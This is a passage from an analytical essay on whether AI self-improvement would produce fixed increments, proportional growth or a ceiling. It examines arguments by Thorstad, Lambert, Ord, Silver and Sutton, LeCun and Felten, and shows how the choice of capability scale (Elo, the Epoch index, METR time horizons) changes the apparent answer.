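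Thorstad adds that software may already be close to the best achievable performance. For language models this now looks doubtful, because the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold. Physical limits on hardware are better established. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that dense circuits overheat, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence, and he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI. Unless the limits are near, we can infer little from them about the size of the next few gains.

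Finally, Thorstad argues that ability grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. In fields where researchers have scores to compare, from chess to weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

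Taken at face value, that record fits fixed increments, since each doubling of computing power added about the same number of points. But the gain per generation stays fixed only while computing power doubles each generation. Suppose a doubling is worth 10 points and a laboratory starts with 1,000 chips and adds 1,000 more per generation. Its gains are 10 points, then 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2. Like the 10/n gains, they shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit.

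However, people did the designing throughout those fifty years, so the record can't show what happens when the designers improve along with the hardware. Thorstad thinks these obstacles put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, which is fair on the evidence he considers. He doesn't claim to have proved that an explosion is impossible.

### Friction inside laboratories

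Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes a similar case based on the daily work of building language models. Lambert accepts that models already help improve models, but he thinks runaway growth would require a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to keep the loop from meeting these conditions, so that in hindsight progress will look "more linear than exponential".

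One source of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse in other ways. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from optimising one number. He recalls that automated searches for better network designs caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

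Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to supervising three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents running similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and they all wait for the same experiments to finish. Lambert also expects office politics to slow progress slightly, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

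Lambert's account also suggests how progress could become linear. Better engineering tools let a laboratory run more experiments, which he describes as a fixed improvement in the rate of experimentation. A laboratory that doubles its rate moves faster from then on, but the doubling doesn't cause another doubling. He expects AI to become superb at improving existing methods, but worries that this won't produce the new paradigms that would allow the next round of large gains.

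Some of this friction may be temporary. A shortage of people who can think up tasks would stop mattering if models took over that work. Lambert predicts that the models will hit the same problem, and Anthropic judged in mid-2026 that people were still much better at choosing goals, which fits his view. But that judgement describes one moment, and models have been taking over more of the research process. Lambert expects them to move from writing low-level code to choosing network architectures.

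The larger difficulty is that lost efficiency makes growth linear only if the share lost keeps rising. Suppose friction wastes 60 per cent of every gain. A loop that would have improved by 10 per cent per generation then improves by 4 per cent, which still compounds. It reaches 100 times its starting level in 118 generations instead of 49. If capability starts at 100 and would otherwise grow by 10 per cent per generation, friction can hold it to a steady 10 points per generation only by wasting half of the potential gain at 200 and nine tenths at 1,000. Lambert does argue that losses rise as laboratories add agents and compute, so his view is consistent. But his forecast depends on how fast they rise, and he gives no measurements of that.

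### What keeps gains from shrinking to nothing

Let E be the effective research effort in one generation, counting people and AI systems and adjusting for skill and duplicated work. Let Y be the yield, the number of points that one unit of effort adds to the successor. The gain is E × Y, which stays constant across generations exactly when E grows by the same factor that Y shrinks by.

Suppose the first gain is 10 points and the yield then halves in every generation:

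| Change in effort per generation | Successive gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 5, 2.5 | Approaches 20 |
| Grows by half | 10, 7.5, 5.6 | Approaches 40 |
| Doubles | 10, 10, 10 | Grows without limit |
| Grows by a factor of 2.2 | 10, 11, 12.1 | Grows without limit |

The bottom row shows 10 per cent proportional growth from a start of 100. Whether self-improvement stalls or explodes depends on whether effort grows by a factor of somewhat less or somewhat more than two, so rough evidence that "ideas are getting harder to find" does little to settle which will happen.

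The total gain is finite if the multiplication factor k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, never exceeds some fixed number below 1, such as 0.9. If k is always below 1 but approaches it, the total may be finite or infinite. If the nth gain is 10/n points, the total grows without limit, but if it is 10/n² points, the total never exceeds 16.5.

The improvement function makes each gain depend only on the builder's capability. If the gain varies smoothly with capability, and a builder at any level can make something at least slightly better than itself, then capability can't level off. If it levelled off at 150, for example, the gains would have to shrink to zero as systems approached 150. But a builder at 150 can still add something, and builders just below it can add nearly as much, so their successors would soon pass 150.

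Under a smooth rule of this kind, gains that die away therefore imply a level at which a builder can no longer make anything better than itself. For Chalmers's halving series, that level is about 121.4. Increasing difficulty doesn't create such a level on its own. Even if the gain fell tenfold with every 10-point rise in capability, progress would become very slow but never reach a ceiling. A laboratory with only a few dozen generations left might not notice the difference, but anyone who predicts a ceiling has to explain what sets it.

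## The case for a fixed target

The usual explanation for a ceiling is that the level a model reaches in training depends on its data, verifier, computing power and network design, and hardly at all on who ran the training. A more capable builder makes fewer mistakes and finishes sooner, but its successor ends up at the same level. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this view of data. It says the quality of a system's training material limits how far the system can improve, however it gathers or generates that material.

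### A target that the verifier sets

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that one simple kind of self-training works this way. Their model is a linear regression, which estimates a list of unknown numbers from noisy examples. It makes a first estimate from real data and uses that estimate to generate new examples. A verifier accepts the examples that fit its own estimate of the numbers, and the model re-estimates them from the accepted examples alone.

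Over many rounds, the estimate converges on the verifier's best guess. The remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed share each round, apart from random noise that fades as the number of accepted examples grows. This is the fixed-target rule, with the verifier setting T. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but doesn't change the value it converges to.

Suppose the true value of one number is 10, the verifier believes it is 9, and the model starts at 12. If each round closes a fifth of the distance to 9, the estimates run 12, 11.4, 10.9, 10.5, 10.2 and then almost exactly 10, after which they keep falling towards 9. An observer would see accuracy improve for five rounds and then slowly decline, although the procedure had not changed.

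Small image and text models also improved and then levelled off in the group's experiments. But the theorem assumes a fixed verifier, so it doesn't cover a loop in which each system also builds a better one. It also assumes a problem with one correct answer, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model.

### Ord's six ceilings

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop a self-improvement loop, ranging from limits that no mind could pass to limits in the system that starts it.

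| Ceiling | Example | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect player still loses a game that starts with too large a handicap | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star to supply energy | Expansion to other stars, which is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Another kind of computer |
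| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste much of its computing power | Another kind of learning system |
| Training data | Nobody has written down the skills that people can't put into words | New measurements, practice or tests |
| The starting system | Successors grow so complicated that no system in the line can manage them | A different starting point |

An explosion might stop much lower than the first of these, and two explosions might stop at different levels. Ord observes that people often assume an explosion would stop only at the first, and so picture its end product as perfectly rational or all-knowing.

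Only the first ceiling is permanent. The others depend on how the AI is built or what resources are available, so they set a lasting target only if the builders can't change either.

Ord models the approach to a ceiling with logistic growth, in which a damping term is tiny at first and later dominates. A version with discrete generations is g(C) = C + 0.1C(1 − C/1,000). At a capability of 100, the gain is 9 points, or 9 per cent. At 500 it is 25 points, or 5 per cent, and at 900 it is 9 points, or 1 per cent. Far below the ceiling, this rule is nearly proportional. Close to it, each generation closes about a tenth of the gap, as in the fixed-target model. So the existence of a ceiling doesn't show that today's gains are independent of the builder. They would be independent only if the ceiling were close, or if training brought every competent builder's successor to the same level.

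### Running out of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton say the data ceiling is already close, because developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model. More human data wouldn't remove the ceiling, because it wouldn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet.

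Human judgement imposes a similar limit. When people rate a model's proposals without trying them out, the model can't learn a better strategy if its raters don't recognise that it is better. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They imagine an agent trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which would explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on the experts of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each theory by testing ideas against the world, and even a smarter agent trained only on the old texts would have lacked the results of those tests.

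This is a good argument about imitation, but it may put the ceiling too low. A model that has learned from chemists and statisticians can combine their knowledge in ways that no single person has. Synthetic data also helps when it is checked. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified selection of synthetic data did better, in some settings, than models trained on the full human-written dataset.

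Silver and Sutton think AI will pass this ceiling if agents act, observe what happens and learn from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. They argue that the method of producing data must improve as the agent does, because a strong agent soon outgrows any static method. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

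A proof checker limits what AlphaProof can learn, but it accepts every valid proof, including those far beyond the ability of any living mathematician. A fixed verifier can therefore set a target so high that it doesn't limit progress in practice for a long time.

The remedy is less convincing for goals that are harder to score. Silver and Sutton admit earlier reinforcement learning mastered games and simulators but didn't extend to open-ended problems. They suggest a network that combines real-world measurements to suit a user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. People would then judge results instead of proposals. This should raise the ceiling, but the system would still depend on what people notice and report.

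### What a closed loop can't learn

Information theory seems to offer a more general proof. The mutual information between two things, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is what the current model holds, and Z is a successor that learns only from that model's outputs. The data-processing inequality then gives:

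I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

When a self-improvement loop has no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no verifier independent of the current model, the successor can't contain more information about the world than its builder did. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls such a loop "information-closed".

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar result from the training objective. Let Q be the old model's distribution of outputs and R the new one's. If the new model trains to predict samples from the old, its expected error is

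H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's outputs and D measures how far R differs from Q. Training can reduce only D, which reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q. The best possible student is a copy, so g(C) = C.

If outside data makes up a share α of each update, the distance between the model and the source of that data shrinks by a fraction α every generation, which is again the fixed-target rule. Zenil and colleagues point out that even a dwindling share can be enough to bring the distance towards zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining distance is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of the original, and it approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the shares shrink too quickly, and half the original distance always remains.

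The data-processing inequality is a theorem, so anyone who thinks self-improvement can continue has to find a premise that doesn't hold. One such premise is that the loop is closed. Testing a program opens the loop, because the result doesn't depend on what the model that wrote the program expected. Zenil and colleagues say that self-play in chess, proof checking and timing a program on a real machine all keep a loop open, even if the share of human-written material falls to zero.

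The other doubtful premise is that a learner can already use all the information it holds. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people who see the number don't know them. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list that is all zeros except for a single 1. If the list has 1,024 entries, the position of the 1 takes 10 bits to specify, and a learner with time to read only half the list gets 5.5 of them on average. With time to read the rest, the learner can find the 1 even though the list hasn't changed.

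*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. A short program can state the rules and the learning method, so by standard measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think these measures leave out what matters. They propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract, and by that measure computation can create information.

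Much AI research also involves working out latent facts. The code, data and random numbers in a training run largely determine how the resulting model will score on a given test. Finding out the score means running the experiment, which takes computing power but no new observations of nature. The information argument therefore puts no ceiling on the search for better algorithms, though it does limit what a closed loop can learn about a new drug's side effects or what customers want.

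Whether the verifier has to improve also matters. Zenil and colleagues note that the rules of chess can stay fixed forever, but an intelligence explosion would have to spread into new fields, which need new tests. If one model both makes and judges the proposals, its score may rise only because it agrees with itself more. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a loop in which a judge wrote plausible critiques every round while quality collapsed. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own questions and took its most frequent answer as correct, and accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds.

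### Code that runs at half speed

For some parts of AI development, the limit on improvement can be calculated. One example is a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, a better version can run at most twice as fast. In general, a kernel that runs at a fraction u of the maximum can speed up by a factor of at most 1/u.

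Suppose a mediocre optimiser halves the unused share of a chip's capacity in each generation. Use of the chip rises from 50 per cent to 75, 87.5 and 93.75, so the speed-ups are 1.5, 1.17 and 1.07. A brilliant optimiser reaches 99 per cent at the first attempt, making the code 1.98 times as fast. The mediocre one overtakes it in the sixth generation. Greater ability saved five generations, which could be worth a lot of money, but it did not increase the final speed.

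This limit applies to one calculation on one chip. A better algorithm might need half as many operations, or get by with less precise numbers, and a new chip would have a higher maximum. Savings of different kinds can also multiply. If a laboratory could double its use of the chip, halve the operations per training example and halve the number of examples, training would take an eighth of the time. Adding up the ceilings on known components therefore gives a limit for the whole only if nobody finds a new kind of saving. (How far today's software is from its limits is an empirical matter.)

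### A series of fixed targets

Suppose capability starts at 100 with a target of 200, and each generation closes half the gap. After every fourth generation, a discovery such as a new method or data source doubles the target.

| Generation | Target during that generation | Capability | Gain on the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 193.8 | 3% |
| 5 | 400 | 296.9 | 53% |
| 6 | 400 | 348.4 | 17% |
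| 7 | 400 | 374.2 | 7% |
| 8 | 400 | 387.1 | 3% |
| 9 | 800 | 593.6 | 53% |

Someone who measured only every fourth generation would record about 194, 387, 774 and 1,548, which looks like steady proportional growth of 19 per cent per generation, even though every climb approaches a plateau. If each discovery instead added 100 points to the target, the same observer would see nearly fixed increments. The long-run pattern depends far more on the size and timing of the discoveries than on the improvement function within each climb.

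In Silver and Sutton's account, reinforcement learning in simulators produced systems that were champions at backgammon, Go and video games but could do little else. Training on human text then gave models breadth, but they lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to give models both breadth and the ability to discover.

Successive targets may also come from different parts of the industry. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. If software gains alone are too weak to sustain an explosion, AI-driven advances in chip technology might still do so, followed by increased chip production. The later loops have longer delays, since building a chip factory takes longer than training a model. Each target could therefore be higher than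 the last but take longer to reach.

### Do better systems find the next source sooner?

In the example, the targets rise on a schedule that does not depend on the systems' ability. If better systems made the discoveries sooner, so that the target doubled every three generations and then every two, average growth would rise from 19 per cent per generation to 26 and then 41. Each target would still be fixed while it lasted, but how quickly the targets rose would depend on the ability of the systems.

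There is a good argument that greater ability at least lets a model learn from more of the sources that already exist. In reinforcement learning, a model that fails every attempt at a task learns little from it, so a week-long programming project is little use as practice until the model can sometimes finish one. In the training that Wang and colleagues studied, the model was rewarded most for writing questions to which it gave the same answer about half the time, so the useful questions should get harder as it improves. Silver and Sutton expect a shift toward learning from experience partly because agents can now operate computers on their own.

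Inventing a new kind of source or method is different. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 mistakes, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing (making small changes and keeping those that raise a score). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test of the other skills research needs. AI agents received the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results. The papers' authors graded the work. The agents could do the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

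Salvaggio concludes that agents left alone tend to repeat themselves when they need to look for new information. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* reports a related weakness, that autonomous agents often ignore new information in favour of what they learned in training.

These findings count against the idea that current systems can raise their own targets without help. They don't show whether better systems are better at this, so the ceiling could be lasting or temporary. To find out, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same open-ended problems and see whether the later ones abandon bad approaches sooner. Until then, the strongest version of the fixed-target view is that the course of progress depends mainly on people as long as they supply the new sources and methods.

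### LeCun's ceiling for language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, believes that large language models have a ceiling. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He wants to replace them with "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. His design, JEPA, builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word.

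Speaking in India in February 2026, he argued that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He estimated that all public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. He also said that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

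The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems, because equal numbers of bytes needn't be equally useful. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, while text contains conclusions that other people reached over centuries. The robots are better evidence, since they show a gap in the ability that LeCun thinks text can't provide.

Recent results don't suggest that overall progress has levelled off. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November 2026, in a report commissioned by Anthropic, that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in a year as they would previously have gained in two. Leading systems also learn from more than text, because reinforcement learning lets them practise against tests. Zenil and colleagues say that leading developers have added symbolic methods to recent systems, including Fable and Astra, so these systems are no longer purely statistical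 language models. LeCun could answer that benchmarks mostly cover tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that success on them is weak evidence of ability in the physical world.

But LeCun grants that language models are strong in code and mathematics, which are the main skills used in AI research. A ceiling on their understanding of the physical world might therefore still allow a lot of self-improvement. And if language models became good enough at research to design the world models he wants, his ceiling would not apply to those world models.

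## How the scale and the clock change the answer

All three models can describe the same series of systems, depending on the scale used to measure them. Suppose an image classifier gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong, and each successor has half the error rate of the system before it.

| Generation | Correct answers | Answers per mistake | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 | 0 |
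| 1 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 | 3 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 80 | 4 |

Suppose each successor has half the error rate of the AI that built it. The percentage of correct answers then moves halfway to 100 with each successor, as in the fixed-target model. The number of answers per mistake doubles, which is proportional growth, and the number of times the error rate has halved goes up by one, which is a fixed increment.

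Proportional gains on any scale become fixed increments on its logarithm. If g(C) = mC, then log g(C) = log C + log m. A system that improves by 10 per cent per generation goes from 100 to 110 to 121. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so each generation adds about 0.041. Conversely, if a score rises by a fixed increment each generation, 10 raised to that score grows by a constant percentage.

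Changing the scale can also turn a fixed-target model into a proportional one. If each successor closes a fifth of the gap to a target of 150, a gap of 50 shrinks to 40 and then 32, and one divided by the gap rises by 25 per cent each time. This is an odd measure of capability, but it ranks the systems in the same order as the original scale. Knowing which systems are better is therefore not enough to choose between the models.

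### Chess ratings

Elo ratings estimate chess players' strength from their results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the odds in that player's favour are 10^(D/400) to 1. A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, which means an expected score of 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1.

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used these ratings to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that the best chess programs had improved in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, exponential increases in a machine's intelligence will bring only linear increases in its ability to design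 other machines.

Thorstad also cites Elo ratings in chess and Go as evidence that ability grows much more slowly than hardware. Ord replies that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. In this standard model of contests, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Felten puts the historical gain at about 50 Elo points a year, which multiplies strength by 1.33 each year. Over 30 years, that is 1,500 points, or a 5,600-fold increase in strength. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

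Felten had already considered this objection. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he defines an exponential version of the ratings, "ExpElo", and accepts that it predicts results exactly as well as Elo does. He prefers Elo as the more natural measure of skill. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

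That is good evidence that Elo is convenient for comparing people. It doesn't show that going from 3,200 to 3,400 is as large an achievement as going from 1,200 to 1,400, let alone that the two steps would improve a machine's ability to design machines equally. When a reader objected that chess results only rank players, Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess but maintained that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But error rates have the same problem, since the classifier's record fits all three models.

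Comparing outputs with inputs looks more promising. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. Even on Ord's exponential scale, that multiplies strength by only 1.19 to 1.41, an elasticity of roughly a quarter to a half with respect to hardware.

This result also depends on the scale. The fourth power of strength ranks players just as well, and on that scale doubling the hardware multiplies the score by 2 to 4. We also don't know whether other kinds of thinking respond to hardware as chess programs do. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, but this extrapolates a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence far beyond the range of real brains.

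Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to supply a measure that shows exponential improvement, and says that nobody has supplied a plausible one. Exponential improvement alone is easy to show, because the exponential of any measure that improves linearly will do. But Thorstad also requires that Chalmers's proportionality thesis hold on the chosen measure, since the argument depends on it. This requirement is harder to meet, and neither Elo nor ExpElo meets it.

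### Three scales for AI systems

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, resembles Elo with benchmarks in place of opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method behind it. They assume that a system's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so they could compare systems that had never taken the same test.

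The fit leaves the zero point and the size of a unit undetermined. If we add the same number to every capability and every difficulty, no predicted score changes. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15 per cent more capable. Had Epoch set them at 30 and 50, GPT-5 would look 67 per cent more capable, and the index would make the same predictions. Percentage differences on this index are therefore meaningless, as they are for temperatures in Celsius.

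Differences between scores on the index do have a meaning, because equal differences multiply the odds of success on a benchmark question by the same factor. If 10 points raise the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, the next 10 raise them to 4:1. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. This isn't evidence for fixed increments over proportional growth, because a straight line on the index is exponential growth in the odds. The spacing of the points also depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose largely for its simplicity.

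METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes half the time. This scale has a real zero and a familiar unit, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates were close to a logarithm of it:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. In the formula's units, the best systems were improving by about 0.55 a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 and doubles it about every four months. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05 that corresponds to a 48-fold longer horizon. The same progress looks linear when plotted on the index and exponential when plotted as a time horizon.

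Even with a natural unit, we don't know which steps are equally large. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might be harder than going from 100 hours to 200, because extra length may hardly matter for a system that can plan and correct its own mistakes. Or it might be easier, because long projects require skills that short ones don't.

Effective compute also has a natural zero. Ord points out that models of self-improvement often track algorithmic efficiency because intelligence is hard to measure. In such models, the amount of AI labour a laboratory can run grows, but the individual AIs need not get smarter.

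| Scale | Same number of points each generation | Same percentage each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The odds of success on a given benchmark rise by the same factor | Depends on an arbitrary zero point |
| METR's time horizon | Tasks of 1 hour, 2 hours, 3 hours | Tasks of 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours |
| Effective compute | 1, 2 and 3 times the starting level | 1, 2 and 4 times the starting level |

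### What survives a change of scale

Some facts are the same on every scale that ranks systems in the same order, such as whether a successor is better than its builder and whether two builders of different ability produce equally good successors. The fixed-target model, in the version where one step reaches the target, is therefore a claim about the world that doesn't depend on the units.

Changing the scale also usually doesn't change whether growth has a limit. Ord calls two scales "similar" if unlimited growth on either one implies unlimited growth on the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. If capability passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, so a singularity (growth to infinity in a finite time) on either scale is also a singularity on the other.

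Growth can be super-exponential in a score but not in its logarithm. Suppose a capability score grows at a continuously compounded rate of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the pattern continues. The score grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm rises only roughly with the square of time.

Chess seems to have a limit on both of Felten's scales, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player errs on 1 per cent of moves and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then averages one error every two games, so at least half of the games contain no errors. An error-free game is at least a draw, so even if every error loses, the player scores at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent and must be within 200 Elo points of perfection. Felten cited an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play, when the best programs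 were rated around 3,400 to 3,500. Exponentiating the ratings would make the maximum a larger number, but there would still be a maximum.

The exception arises when one scale goes to infinity while the other stops at a finite value. In Ord's example, as a system's share of correct answers approaches 100 per cent, its average time between failures grows without limit. If the system stops making mistakes altogether on 1 June, the graph of time between failures goes to infinity that day, while the graph of correct answers reaches 100 per cent. A system that always gets a certain kind of task right is not paradoxical, even though one measure of its reliability is infinite.

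A coordinate singularity is physicists' term for an infinity that comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens there. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could become infinite in the same way. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. The same may be true of effective compute, given Ord's doubts about work that no verifier can score.

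### From convention to fact

Whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially is a matter of convention, and so is much of the dispute between proportional growth and fixed increments in AI when the only evidence is a capability score. The dispute becomes factual when we ask how one measurable quantity responds to another. For self-improvement, the obvious quantity to measure is research output.

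Equal gains on an index can correspond to either proportional or fixed gains in research output. Suppose each generation gains 10 points. If every 10 points halve the time a system needs to finish the same research project, research speed doubles each generation and grows about a thousandfold in ten generations. If every 10 points instead let the system run ten more experiments a month, output rises by a fixed increment, and a laboratory that began with 100 experiments a month only doubles its output in ten generations.

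Burtsev builds a scale of this kind. He takes a fixed set of research tasks, holds the required quality and the prices of resources constant, and finds the lowest cost of completing each task. Capability is then the weighted average of

ln(original cost / current cost)

Each time the cost of every task halves, capability rises by 0.69. We can now ask whether, once research tasks cost half as much, the next generation halves their cost again on the same budget. The answer does not depend on how we scale capability.

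The main weakness of this scale is that it leaves out new abilities, because a task that no earlier system could do at any price has no original cost to compare with. The scale also requires a fixed set of tasks, although researchers change what they work on as their tools improve. Burtsev therefore calls his measure a local coordinate for research capability and doesn't offer it as a universal measure of intelligence.

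A scale used for another purpose may need a different reference point. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten imagines an AI whose error rate falls exponentially on a task that people already do. If each right answer has a fixed value, the AI adds no benefit until it overtakes people, then adds a lot quickly, then adds almost nothing more as its accuracy nears 100 per cent. That is a reasonable simple model for one narrow task. But a small improvement in reliability might be worth far more in AI research, where one mistake can ruin a long experiment.

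### From generations to years

Time is easier to measure than capability, because everyone agrees how long a year is. Economists often describe growth over time with the equation

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant and p is a power. When p is 0, capability rises at a constant rate, as it does when fixed increments arrive at regular intervals. When p is 1, the rate is proportional to capability, which gives exponential growth and matches the proportional model. Powers in between give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. With p at one half, for example, capability grows roughly with the square of time.

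When p is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. In this table, all three systems start at 100 and initially gain 10 points a year.

| Years | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | Infinite |

Nobody in the field seems to expect infinite capability. Ord compares these singularities to those in physics, where a singularity usually means that the model must break down before that point.

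In Felten's chess analogy, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence at time t grows like t × log t, barely faster than a straight line. This result depends on his choice of Elo as the measure of chess strength. If machine design instead responded to intelligence as chess strength on a non-Elo scale responds to hardware, the rate of improvement would be proportional to intelligence raised to a power p between a quarter and a half. Intelligence would then grow like t to a power between 1.33 and 2. That is noticeably faster but still far short of exponential growth, so his doubt about an explosion does not depend entirely on preferring Elo.

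Growth can also be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although the equation misleadingly suggests otherwise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of capability growing at a rate of A × log A. The time needed to reach infinite capability is the sum of the times needed for each small gain, and the time per unit of gain is one divided by the rate. This sum is finite for a rate of A² but infinite for A × log A, so in the second case capability grows doubly exponentially (its logarithm grows exponentially) but never becomes infinite.

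### Why a singularity needs shrinking generations

A differential equation like this one assumes that every improvement immediately starts to produce more improvement. In AI development, the successor has to be finished first. Ord compares this delay to that of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

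With steps of fixed length, no improvement function can produce a singularity. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each gain is the square of the builder's capability. The first four successors have capabilities of 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each takes a year to build, capability is still finite after four years and in every later year. The continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity after six months.

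Only a shortening of the steps can change this. Let t(n) be the time taken by the nth generation and G(n) its gain. Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

t(1) + t(2) + t(3) + … is finite

G(1) + G(2) + G(3) + … is infinite

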